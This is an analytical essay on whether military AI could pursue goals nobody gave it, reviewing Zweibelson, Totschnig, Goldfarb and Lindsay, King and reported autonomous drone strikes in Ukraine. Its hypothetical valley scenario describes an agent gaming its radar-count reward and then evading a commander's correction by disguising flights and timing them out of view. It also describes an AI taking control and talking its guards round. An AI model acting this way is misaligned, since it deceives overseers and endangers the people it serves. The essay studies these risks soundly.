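# Could military AI become an agent with its own ends, and what would that mean for war?

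## What it would mean for a weapon to have ends of its own

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does military work that once required human perception or judgement, such as recognising a tank in a video feed, steering a drone without a radio link or drafting a plan of attack. Armies treat it, like rifles and radar, as a means to ends that people choose. Some military thinkers and AI researchers argue that weaponised AI could come to pursue ends nobody gave it. Others doubt that the idea makes sense for a machine.

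People often merge the question of how much humans still decide when they use such a weapon with the question of whether the machine's behaviour serves a goal that nobody asked for. Answering one does not answer the other. A sea mine, for example, has no goals, yet it explodes under a ship without anyone's approval at that moment, perhaps years after a crew laid it. Software that only drafts plans for an officer to sign could still skew those plans towards a goal the officer never intended.

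### Two senses of "autonomous"

In debates about weapons, "autonomous" has a narrow meaning. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies the word to any weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the particular group of targets, that an operator has selected.

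The Department distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. With a homing missile, for example, a pilot picks out a ship and fires, and the missile's seeker guides it to the ship. Nobody steers the missile after launch, but the Department classes such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided the crew fire them so that the seeker, when it switches on, will most probably have only the chosen target in view.

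The Israeli Harpy, a loitering drone in service since the early 1990s, stays in the air over an area, finds radars by their transmissions and dives on them. People choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the American definition. The same article describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, an operator must make the final call on each attack. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on what commanders permit as well as on what the machine can do. The definition may also change, since by late July 2026 the White House had given the Pentagon 90 days to review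 and update the directive that contains it.

Philosophers use "autonomy" for something much more demanding. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, traces the word to the Greek for "self" and "law" and to Immanuel Kant's idea of giving oneself the law. In this sense, an autonomous agent decides its own goal. Engineers, he observes, take a fixed goal for granted. An autonomous weapon in their sense has the goal of neutralising all enemy combatants in a chosen area and nobody else, and it decides only how to achieve that goal. By the philosophers' standard, the Harpy has no autonomy. Yet the philosophers' kind of autonomy lies behind the deeper public unease. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, finds that unease most vivid in the picture of a superintelligent machine whose self-generated goals diverge from humanity's.

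The planning agent falls between the Harpy and that picture. Developers build one by connecting a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write and reason in words, to tools, memory and a control program, so that it can plan and act over many steps. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for a future in which such agents propose courses of action to commanders, test them and carry them out. According to Just Security, it is unclear where agentic warfare fits in the Pentagon's categories, which focus on the weapon system. A planning agent may never fire anything itself, but it bears more directly on the philosophers' question than the Harpy does, because it works out intermediate goals that no officer spelled out.

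A system is a tool if people set its goals and decide when to use it. It is an agent if it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, adjusting to what it observes. A system can be both. For example, a planning agent is also a tool if an officer sets its goal and it works only when the officer calls on it.

### Ends, ways and means

Military planners commonly divide a strategy into ends, ways and means. The end is the result they seek, such as safe passage for aircraft over a valley. The ways are the courses of action meant to achieve it, such as disabling the radars there. The means are the people, weapons and supplies they use.

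Weapons are among the means. A Harpy also determines a small part of the ways, because its software selects which radar to strike and when. A planning agent could determine most of the ways. Whether humans would still set the ends depends partly on the agent's level in the hierarchy, because a way at one level becomes an end at the level below. "Blind the radars" is a way for the air commander and an end for the squadron that receives the order. An agent that chooses the ways at headquarters therefore also sets the ends for everyone below.

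People may also have less control than they seem to when they keep hold of the final objective. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece on AI in warfare, argues that a system that controls the number and variety of options a commander sees can steer her towards choices she would not have made alone, often without her noticing. The piece offers no measurements, but even a badly designed menu can have this effect.

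### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the role people have in the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the weapon and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part after launch.

Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous ones. The match is inexact. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even though that person may be unable to call it back. The categories also become less clear as time passes after launch. In the article's hypothetical example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If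 the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether a human selected those targets.

A person in the loop may also decide less than the phrase suggests. A Stanford FSI publication warns that oversight may be an illusion when the human relies on the same inputs as the machine. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a related weakness called automation bias. These concerns lead to demands for meaningful human control, though governments and lawyers dispute exactly what that means. But even perfect control over each attack would settle only who decides, and the loop vocabulary has no term for what a system's behaviour is aimed at.

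### One mission at four degrees of self-direction

Self-direction comes in degrees, and a single mission can illustrate four of them. Suppose an air commander must get transport aircraft through a valley that an enemy air defence site covers with radar-guided missiles. She orders the site suppressed from four until five in the morning, which means keeping it from working for that hour, either by destroying it or in some other way.

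At the first degree, the system chooses the means. An officer tells a group of loitering drones which stretch of the valley to search, what type of radar to look for and how long to search, and the software picks the routes and when to dive. The Harpy belongs at this degree, even though no person has to approve its attack.

At the second degree, a planning agent receives the whole order and sets its own subgoals. It may send a decoy so that the enemy crew switch their radar on, jam the crew's link to a neighbouring battery, and hold two drones back in case a spare radar appears. No officer named these steps, but they all serve the hour of safe passage, and the agent drops them if the commander cancels the flight.

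Now suppose the developers trained the agent in simulation and scored it by the number of radars destroyed. In the valley it launches decoy after decoy, because each one draws another enemy crew into switching on a radar that the drones can then hit. The agent destroys more radars, but the transports fly into a defence that is more alert than before. This is the third degree, in which the agent pursues a goal its commanders did not intend.

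At the fourth degree, the agent keeps pursuing its goal despite correction. After the commander notices the decoys and forbids more, it might list the same flights in the schedule as reconnaissance, or time them for minutes when her staff cannot see them. A drone that misses a recall order because it is beyond radio range does not qualify, since it would have turned back had the order arrived and does not adapt its behaviour to get around the order.

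The border between the second and third degrees is the hard one to draw, because an officer's intention covers more than the officer spells out. The order to suppress the site plainly covers using a decoy, but not shutting down the grid that powers both the radar and a town with a hospital. Many subgoals will fall between these, and two competent officers might disagree about them.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use a coarser scale, taken from a 1990 model of intelligent control. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing objectives of one's own. They oppose building anything at the highest level without responsible human oversight. But "developing its own objectives" could describe both the decoy that helps the transports and the radar hunt that endangers them, and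 the difference between those is what matters to a commander. They also claim, with little argument, that weapons that only adapt would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if they had no oversight. Whether or not that is right, a weapon can be dangerous without goals of its own.

The degrees do not correspond to whether a human is in the loop. The Harpy is at the lowest degree, even though nobody approves its attack. An officer could approve every flight by the radar-hunting agent, because each decoy looks sensible on its own, and the agent could still be at the third degree.

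### Where a goal that nobody chose could come from

A trained system can acquire such a goal in at least three ways. A misspecified goal is an instruction or reward, like the count of destroyed radars, that leads to something its author did not want when followed literally. A wrongly learned goal arises when the training examples fit two goals equally well and the system learns the unintended one, as when software trained only on enemy radars beside missile launchers learns to target the launchers. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another, as when it tries to stay switched on to finish a mission.

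Adewumi and colleagues list reward hacking, a close relative of the misspecified goal, among the known faults of present systems. In reward hacking, a system that learns by trial and error earns a high score through behaviour its designers did not intend. An instrumental goal can be harder to foresee than either of the other kinds, because the instruction behind it may be exactly what people meant.

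A system has ends of its own when its behaviour is guided by goals that nobody who built or commands it intended. It doesn't need to be conscious, since the radar hunt would go the same way whether or not the agent felt anything. It doesn't need to hate anyone either. The agent has nothing against the transport crews, but their safety was never part of its score. It also doesn't need free will, because its behaviour may follow entirely from its training and inputs.

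A weapon with ends of its own would change its behaviour as circumstances changed, so as to reach the same result. An ordinary malfunction does not show this pattern. The U.S. Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that strikes people or objects commanders did not mean to target, and the causes of failure it lists include jamming, coding errors and enemy decoys. A missile that a decoy lures into a fishing boat has failed in this way. It had no goal of hitting fishing boats, and the next missile of the same type will have no tendency to seek them out.

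### When it is right to say that a machine has a goal

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that treating a thing as having beliefs and goals is justified when it helps people predict the thing's behaviour. *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his essays in the London Review of Books, describes three stances people can take towards a thing. They treat the weather as a physical system that obeys the laws of nature, a computer as an object designed to fulfil certain functions, and an animal as holding beliefs relevant to its goals and acting rationally on them. Dennett called the third the intentional stance and sometimes extended it even to a thermostat. Stephen Stich's essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as holding that some computers undeniably are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious, because taking this stance is the most efficient way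 to predict their behaviour.

Even a thermostat can pass this test, which may make it seem too easy, but talk of goals adds very little for a thermostat or a homing missile because anyone who knows how the device works can predict its behavior without it. Goals are more useful for predicting a planning agent. No one can work out its next move by reading the billions of numbers inside a language model, but assuming that "it is trying to keep that radar silent" may predict the move quite well. Dennett's view also suggests that we could look for an unintended goal by finding situations in which safe passage and destroyed radars call for different actions, and seeing which goal predicts what the agent does.

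Totschnig has a far more demanding standard for full autonomy, which includes the capacity to change one's own final goal, the goal that all of an agent's other goals serve. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, deny that a rational machine would ever do this. They argue that a rational agent judges every action by its final goal, and since giving up that goal would make it less likely to be fulfilled, the agent never has a reason to give it up. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips, which turns the whole universe into paper clips without ever reconsidering that goal.

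Totschnig replies that a goal always depends on how the agent understands the world. People state goals in terms that rest on theories, and a machine that learns may revise those theories. An order that mentioned phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, would leave a modern chemist unsure what to do. The paper-clip machine would likewise have to decide whether an object is still a paper clip when there is no paper left for it to hold. The same reasoning applies to his own example of a weapon. A machine ordered to attack only enemy combatants might, as it learned more, change whom it counts as a combatant, even though the wording of its orders stayed the same.

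He goes further and claims that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that goals get their force from values, and would therefore adopt only goals it found valid. He considers this incontrovertible, but a defender of Bostrom can answer that a machine might understand what it is to justify a goal and still not be moved by the lack of a justification. The argument about meaning is stronger because it assumes only that the machine can learn.

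Totschnig claims only that full autonomy is possible in principle. He wrote in 2020 that existing systems were safe from such drift because their picture of the world covered one domain and stayed fixed while they operated. A language model's picture of the world is not limited to one domain, but it still stays fixed during use if the model's weights do not change.

The radar-hunting agent passes Dennett's test because we can predict its behaviour from its goal of hunting radars, but it fails Totschnig's because training gave it that goal and it has never revised it. Dennett's less demanding test is the relevant one for the crews of the transports, because a machine that never revises a goal nobody intended would put them in the same danger as one that chose the goal itself.

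## Ben Zweibelson's argument that weapons could stop being tools, and its critics

Ben Zweibelson, a retired American infantry officer, was directing an innovation group at U.S. Space Command when he published *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an essay on where weapons might lead over the next century. Zweibelson (2023) argued that weapons could stop being means to human ends and become "emergent ends in themselves". The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will one day sound to a computer like the slow sounds of whales. Zweibelson calls the essay a thought piece, but it makes a step-by-step argument, and some steps are much stronger than others.

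### From in the loop to under it

Zweibelson starts from the claim that people have directed every past war. The stirrup, gunpowder and the atomic bomb changed how people fought, but people still decided whom to fight and why. He regards war as a human invention, noting that chimpanzees attack one another but have no strategies, laws or religions.

The claim is true of manufactured weapons, but armies have long used people and animals that had ends of their own. Some mercenaries changed sides for better pay. War elephants sometimes panicked and trampled the troops behind them, and the Roman historian Livy reports that Carthaginian drivers carried a mallet and chisel to kill an elephant that ran out of control. A manufactured weapon that its owners had to restrain in this way would be new.

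Zweibelson then argues that machines are outgrowing people's ability to direct them. Hypersonic missiles leave defenders very little time, and a drone swarm presents more targets than one operator can follow. The volume of data is also growing, and he compares the battlefield with Twitter. Its users were posting more than 500 million messages a day, far too many for human reviewers, so the company used software to filter them. He adds that people are poorly equipped to operate in space, the deep ocean and cyberspace, where armed forces increasingly compete.

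Zweibelson describes people moving to weaker positions as machines take on more. In most military systems, he says, a person is still in the loop. His example of a human on the loop is a defence system that fires at incoming rockets immediately but waits for an operator if it detects something as large as an aircraft. He prefers "behind the loop" to the usual "out of the loop" because people in that position trail after decisions the machine has already made. Finally, people could end up "under the loop", where a machine also makes the strategic decisions and they live with the results.

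One case in the history he recounts suggests that this slide has limits. In 1958 the United States switched on the first part of SAGE, a computer network that processed radar reports because jet bombers had made air defence too fast for older methods. By the time engineers completed it in 1963, Soviet intercontinental missiles had made it largely useless and had cut the warning time further. Yet leaders, who had let the computers calculate where to send interceptors, kept the decision to use nuclear weapons, whose failure they feared most. Zweibelson himself expects people to keep the most catastrophic decisions longest, perhaps until an adversary announces that it has given such decisions to a superior machine.

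In the last step Zweibelson describes, weapons turn from means into ends. He writes that this could happen "gradually, even invisibly, or suddenly". He says that today's cruise missile cannot decide to study poetry or join an antiwar protest, but that the systems of later decades will not have such limits.

Zweibelson's wording here blurs being an end in itself with having ends of one's own. An end in itself is ordinarily something people value for its own sake, as a navy might keep building battleships because its admirals love them. That would be a human failing, and the battleships would still be tools. His argument requires the weapon to have ends of its own.

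### Witting and willing people

Zweibelson sums up the human side of this change in a diagram with two axes. One axis is whether people can follow how they and the machine reach decisions together ("witting" or "unwitting"), and the other is whether they take part in the arrangement or resist it ("willing" or "unwilling").

| | Willing | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Witting** | Work with AI because it brings military success | Resist AI because they see it as a danger, or because an enemy has used it against them |
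| **Unwitting** | Accept decisions they can't follow, and may end up as wards of a superior system | Distrust or fight a system they can't understand, and may end up oppressed by it |

Three arrows on the diagram show how people's positions can change. The first runs along the top, where people who still understand the system become more willing to cooperate when it wins battles and less willing when rivals use AI to fool them. The second runs down from the willing and witting to the willing and unwitting, as people keep cooperating after they lose track of what the system is doing. The third runs along the bottom, where people can only submit to a superior power or oppose it.

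The downward arrow describes a plausible danger, because people may keep cooperating out of habit after they have stopped understanding the system. But the two axes measure how much people understand and accept, not whether the machine has any goal of its own. An officer can understand nothing about how a system works while it does exactly what its designers meant, just as most gunners didn't know the mathematics inside a fire-control computer. Another officer might understand quite well that a planning agent favours the wrong targets but lack the authority to withdraw it.

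### The singleton and the enhanced human

Zweibelson places the singleton at the bottom of the diagram. This is Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level of world order, one able to solve all the major problems of global coordination. A sufficiently powerful world government would qualify, so a singleton need not be a machine. Zweibelson observes that no ruler, from Alexander the Great to Genghis Khan, has achieved anything so complete or lasting.

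In Zweibelson's military scenario, an AI reaches human-level intelligence, quickly goes far beyond it, and takes over every important decision, including those about defence. It might take control by force or persuade people to hand it over. Zweibelson cites Bostrom's discussion of kill switches and sealed environments meant to contain such a machine, and his warning that the people guarding it "are not secure systems" either, since a clever enough machine could talk them round.

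The idea of a singleton illustrates the stakes, but it adds little to the case that weapons will acquire ends of their own. Bostrom defines a singleton by how far its authority reaches, whatever its goals, so one could serve exactly the goals its builders intended. A weapon could also pursue an unintended goal with very limited authority; the radar-hunting agent, for example, controlled a few drones in a single valley.

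Zweibelson describes a second route, through enhanced humans. Genetic modification, brain-computer implants, or networks of linked minds might produce people so capable that ordinary soldiers and commanders could not keep up with them. Ordinary people would then be under the loop too. This route doesn't need to explain where new goals come from, since enhanced humans would already have them. But those goals would belong to the people using the weapons, so the weapons themselves could still be tools.

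### Dates from 2030 to 2100

Zweibelson tentatively dates the changes his arrows represent. The shifts in willingness among people who still understand the systems would run from 2030 to somewhere between 2050 and 2070. The loss of understanding would run from about 2040 to 2080, and superior entities would arrive between 2075 and 2100. He adds that the worst case could be half a century or several centuries away.

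He takes the later dates from surveys of AI researchers that Bostrom reported in a book first published in 2014. The respondents gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 percent chance by a date between 2065 and 2093. The surveys were therefore about a decade old when Zweibelson used them. The respondents were also estimating when machines would be able to match people at most work. Weapons could begin pursuing goals that nobody gave them earlier than that, later or never.

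In 2023, Zweibelson expected people to dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two. He reasoned that AI could beat people at a fixed task but failed when the rules changed, and that most of war is not a fixed task.

At the end of 2026, the prediction looks better than the reasoning behind it. People still choose most targets and decide whether to start or stop wars. People also still pilot the drones in Ukraine, because AI becomes unreliable when conditions differ from its training data, according to a Hoover Institution article on AI in war. But the line between narrow and general AI has blurred much faster than Zweibelson expected. A single language model can now draft an operations plan, write software and interpret a photograph, though nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks. People increasingly keep these decisions because of law, policy and caution, and less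 because no machine could attempt them.

Policy is a weaker protection than inability because governments can change it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* already says that in some operations human review is "the step that ensures we lose", and finds this easiest to argue for cyber operations. Official assurances can also be narrower than they sound. An article in War Room, the U.S. Army War College's online journal, quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defence, as saying there is "always a human responsible for the use of force". That person may have to answer for an attack without having chosen its target.

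Similar predictions have failed before, which is a reason for caution. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, recalls that analysts in the 1960s also expected human performance to matter far less in future combat. The first American F-4 Phantom fighters carried no gun because planners believed that guided missiles would settle air battles at a distance, but their crews ended up in close fights over Vietnam. Zweibelson quotes General William Westmoreland, who promised during the same war that computers and sensors would soon find and target the enemy almost instantly. But these forecasts failed because the machines of the time did not work well enough, so we can learn little from them about machines that do.

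### Earlier versions of the argument

The argument from speed is older than the language models behind today's planning agents. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) argued that weapons already in development would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and would fight in conditions too complex for people to follow. He expected the volume of data to make it even harder for people to intervene.

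In 2017 the retired Marine general John Allen and the technology executive Amir Husain called the result "hyperwar". The American Security Project quotes their definition of it as a conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the observe, orient, decide and act (OODA) loop. American officers use this cycle to describe how each side in a fight responds to the other.

The political scientist Giampiero Giacomello argues in *The War of “Intelligent” Machines May Be Inevitable* (2021) that an enemy can use any link between a commander and a weapon to break into the weapon. An army that fears hacking therefore has a reason to cut the link and let the weapon run alone. Giacomello also points to machines' superior speed and focus, and he expects autocracies to care less about human life. He concludes from these three reasons that war between fully autonomous machines may soon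 become inevitable. Zweibelson ends his essay with Giacomello's remark that the loop is "too small for the both of them".

The hacking argument matters because once an army has cut the radio link, nobody can call the weapon back, even if there is plenty of time. This would make any unintended goal more dangerous, but it would not create one, because a weapon without a radio still does what its makers set it to do. Adams, Allen and Husain, and Giacomello all explain how people might lose control of a decision, but not how a weapon might acquire its own goals.

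### Why speed does not supply a goal

Fast weapons have existed for decades without acquiring goals. The U.S. Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can fire without further human action once its crew switches it on, because sailors would react too slowly. The Hoover Institution article groups it with the Patriot air defence system and smart anti-ship mines, and notes that none of them contains AI in the modern sense. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American jet. But when crews changed the batteries' settings, the batteries didn't find other ways to target allied aircraft, as a system with that goal would have done.

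A slow system is not necessarily safe either. A planning agent that spends a week on a campaign plan, with officers reading every draft, could still favour targets that improve its score over targets that matter. Speed and unintended goals can occur separately, so inferring one from the other requires another premise.

The argument lacks the premise that the way people build and instruct these systems gives some of them unintended goals that persist in use. If that is true, speed matters because people who can't keep up with a machine may notice the wrong goal too late to correct it. Without this premise, the argument shows only that weapons could become very fast tools. Such tools could still cause a catastrophe, but they would be pursuing ends that people had given them.

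Zweibelson offers some support for the premise in his discussion of unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns in unlabelled data. He notes that programmers often can't tell what such a system has learned. He also repeats a story that two Facebook chatbots developed a private language and programmers shut them down because they had lost control, though he concedes that the story may be overblown.

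Zweibelson's example of the 2017 experiment is overblown, but it is also more useful than he makes it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train bots to bargain over a set of objects. They rewarded good deals but not readable English, so the bots' English decayed into repetitive shorthand. Nobody lost control of the bots, which kept bargaining for what the researchers had told them to, and the researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. The case does show, on a small and harmless scale, how software can drift away from what its designers wanted when the reward leaves something out, as the reward in the valley left out the safety of the transports.

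Zweibelson also suggests that a sufficiently intelligent weapon would form its own view of war and might want no part in it. This is hard to reconcile with his reliance on Bostrom, who denies that a rational machine would ever give up its final goal. The missile that takes up poetry fits better with Totschnig's view that such a machine could. If Bostrom is right, the danger lies in the goal people first give the machine, and they should look for it in the training. But checking the training would not be enough if Totschnig is right, because the machine could later abandon even a flawless goal.

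Some critics reject the premise that machines could have ends of their own. T.wai's *War and the coming of Artificial Intelligence* holds that machines have no motivation or sense of purpose. Unlike a machine, a soldier asks what he is doing on the battlefield, what the conflict is about, and whether he is willing to die for a country, a religion or a family.

That is a real difference between soldiers and machines. It counts against the idea that a weapon might reject a war on principle, but not against the narrower premise. By Dennett's test, a machine has a goal if assuming so helps people predict what it does, even if it doesn't reflect on the meaning of the conflict. A limited system with a badly chosen reward could satisfy that premise, so this version of the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, the singleton or the year 2075.

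### Goldfarb and Lindsay on prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reach nearly the opposite conclusion about people. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they argue that greater reliance on AI will make the human element in war more important. They reason from economics that when one thing becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap printers increase the demand for ink. Machine learning has made prediction easier, but prediction is useful only with good data and clear judgement, so these become more valuable.

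They divide a decision into four parts, according to a release from Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university: data about a situation, a prediction from the data, a judgement about how to act in line with goals and values, and the action. For the commander in the valley, a prediction might be that a signal is 80 percent likely to come from the enemy's radar. She must then judge how much risk to the transports is acceptable, and whether silencing the radar is worth cutting the power to a hospital. No number of radar recordings can settle these questions, because the answers depend on what she and her government care about.

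Automation should therefore work best where the data are good and people agree on what they want, as in much of supply and maintenance. Combat often lacks both, because the enemy hides, deceives and changes tactics, and allies disagree about the purpose of the fighting. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy, rather than a clean contest between machines. In an earlier version of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they call human judgement a strategic liability as well as an organisational strength. An enemy who knows that an army depends on good data and clear judgement has good reason to attack both.

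This is a strong objection to Zweibelson's picture of people drifting to the edge of the battlefield because machines do everything better. It establishes that judgement is needed, but not that anyone will exercise it. An army under pressure may automate a decision whose purpose it has never worked out. Johnson (2022) also expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur, partly because of the psychology of operators and rivalry between states. If a system ranks three courses of action, for example, the ranking depends on how casualties are weighted against time. An officer who accepts the ranking also accepts those weights, perhaps without knowing what they are.

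Language models make the division harder to maintain. In 2021 it was natural to think of military AI as software that labelled images or estimated probabilities. A language model also makes predictions, but it predicts the next piece of text, which may be a recommendation about which village to defend. Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that any judgement in that recommendation comes from the people who wrote the training text and trained the model. That seems right, but the commander did not choose those people, and they may never have considered the situation she faces.

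Goldfarb and Lindsay's account also helps to identify the premise missing from Zweibelson's argument. Someone has to translate a judgement into a reward or an instruction before a machine can act on it. A count of destroyed radars, for example, is a poor translation of "get the transports through safely". When the judgement is unclear or missing, people are more likely to give the machine a goal they do not hold, so the shortage of judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay expect in war could produce unintended goals.

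### Hunter and Bowen on machine command

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, two scholars of international politics, think AI is unsuited to command at any level. In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023), they base this view on the kind of reasoning that command requires. Deduction applies a general rule to a case. If radars need power and this one has none, it is off. Induction generalises from past cases. If nine out of ten silent radars were moving to a new site, this one probably is too. Abduction proposes an explanation for puzzling and incomplete evidence. If a radar goes silent, lorries arrive in the night and guards appear on a previously unguarded bridge, a commander might guess that the enemy knows about a planned flight and is preparing an ambush.

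Hunter and Bowen argue that war constantly demands abduction, while machine learning works by induction. Because these are different forms of reasoning, they say, more data and faster computers will not close the gap. They conclude that defence leaders who plan for AI commanders have misunderstood both AI and war. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* cites a similar view in the US Marine Corps doctrine manual *Warfighting*, which says that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" and requires the creative ability to devise a practical solution.

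The argument is strongest against systems that classify new cases by their resemblance to old ones. It is weaker against systems that learn by induction and then do something else with what they have learned. Evolution works by blind variation and selection, without reasoning, yet it produced brains that form hypotheses. A language model shown the silent radar, the lorries and the guarded bridge can suggest an ambush, though people dispute whether it reasons its way there or reassembles similar stories from its training. A fair test would use situations unlike anything in the training text, with an enemy who plants false clues, because Hunter and Bowen expect machines to fail under those conditions.

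Even if Hunter and Bowen are right, an AI with bad judgement can still pursue unintended goals, as the radar-hunting agent does despite being a terrible commander. If leaders trust AI generals that do not deserve it, as Hunter and Bowen fear, they may hand authority to a system like that one. The objection is much stronger against the idea of a singleton, which would have to outthink every human opponent in the conditions where Hunter and Bowen say machine learning fails.

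### King on the illusion of automated war

In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), Anthony King, a British sociologist who studies armed forces, argues that the full automation of war is an illusion. Armed forces use AI mainly to process data, so that they can understand the battlefield better, plan operations and find targets. King sees this as the main change, though swarms of machines that fight without people get more attention. Commanders and their staffs still run wars, but they now depend on engineers from technology companies who work closely with them, a partnership King calls a military-tech complex.

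His work corrects the tendency of Zweibelson and many other writers on future war to treat "the human" and "the machine" as rivals for a single role. A modern headquarters contains hundreds of people with different jobs. When software takes over sorting drone video, it may free analysts for other work and create new jobs maintaining the data. More automation can therefore come with more people, without anyone necessarily moving "under the loop".

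A defender of Zweibelson can grant all of this about the present and reply that his essay concerns the second half of the century. That reply is fair but not very informative, since no observation made today could count against it. A better reply is that King refutes only *full* automation, and a machine needs much less than that to pursue an unintended goal. In the uses he describes, which are intelligence, planning and targeting, software influences which options commanders see, and it can skew those options without replacing any officers.

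The partnership with companies could also make such a goal harder to find, because the army knows what it wants from an operation while the company knows what its engineers rewarded during training. An officer who notices that the system keeps proposing radars may have no access to the training record, and the engineer who has access may never see the proposals. People have more chances to catch the error in the crowded headquarters King describes than on Zweibelson's empty battlefield, provided that someone in the headquarters has the time, information and authority to question the software's recommendations.

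## Ukraine, Gaza and Iran: how much people still decide

Recent wars show two ways people can lose the chance to correct a machine. In Ukraine, both armies have reportedly launched drones that picked their own targets with no link to a person. In Gaza, people approved the targets that software proposed, but by some accounts they had only seconds to reject each one. The American war on Iran raises the same worry, though there is less evidence.

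### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with nobody involved after launch. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He said ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, using a setting called "Terminator mode". According to a Ukrainian summary, Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, they covered three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy. They were to destroy whatever their software recognised in a chosen area. The operators saw no video and could not intervene.

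No recording of the attack exists. Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Other outlets reported this as two dead soldiers, at least two, or several. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024, while Главком places it during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, which would fit 2023 better.

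Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy says he was not there, according to another Ukrainian report, *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026). The claim therefore rests on the second-hand account of a drone maker who might want buyers to think his drones are deadly. But he was speaking at an event run by his own government's embassy and describing something that government forbids, which is an odd thing to invent.

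The Ukrainian defence ministry bans full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy said this was why the army had not used the technology more widely, and that officials were discussing a looser rule with companies. An officer from a Ukrainian drone regiment that took no part in the test said his unit always kept an operator in the loop. The sociologist Anthony King said human control is more ethical and still works better in this war.

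### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside an apartment building in the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August, drawing on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, operators launched the drone and about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. As the drone approached, its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks its developers had trained it to recognise.

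On its way to the tanks, the drone failed to clear the apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

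Ukrainian officials think nobody was flying it, for several reasons. None of the drones in the group transmitted radio signals, and investigators found cameras but no antenna for reaching an operator. They also found a small Nvidia computer that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, so specialists could see stored pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone should attack.

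The code is stronger evidence of autonomy than the missing antenna. A drone with no antenna has no live pilot, but it could be flying to coordinates someone typed in before launch. A list of target categories suggests that the software made the final choice.

But much of this evidence comes from other drones of the same type. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the reporters saw the largely intact wreckage of two drones and photographed the computers inside, but that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computers in the photographs, but that does not establish what they were doing in flight. The conclusion that the fatal drone chose its own target is plausible, but it comes from investigators on one side of the war.

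Even if they are right, the choice of target did not cause these deaths. The drone hit a building on the way, as a cruise missile with a poor map might. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, a call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) considers who intended the deaths and argues that the operators chose a category of target, not a victim. But people did choose to send an experimental weapon they could not recall towards a petrol station in a city.

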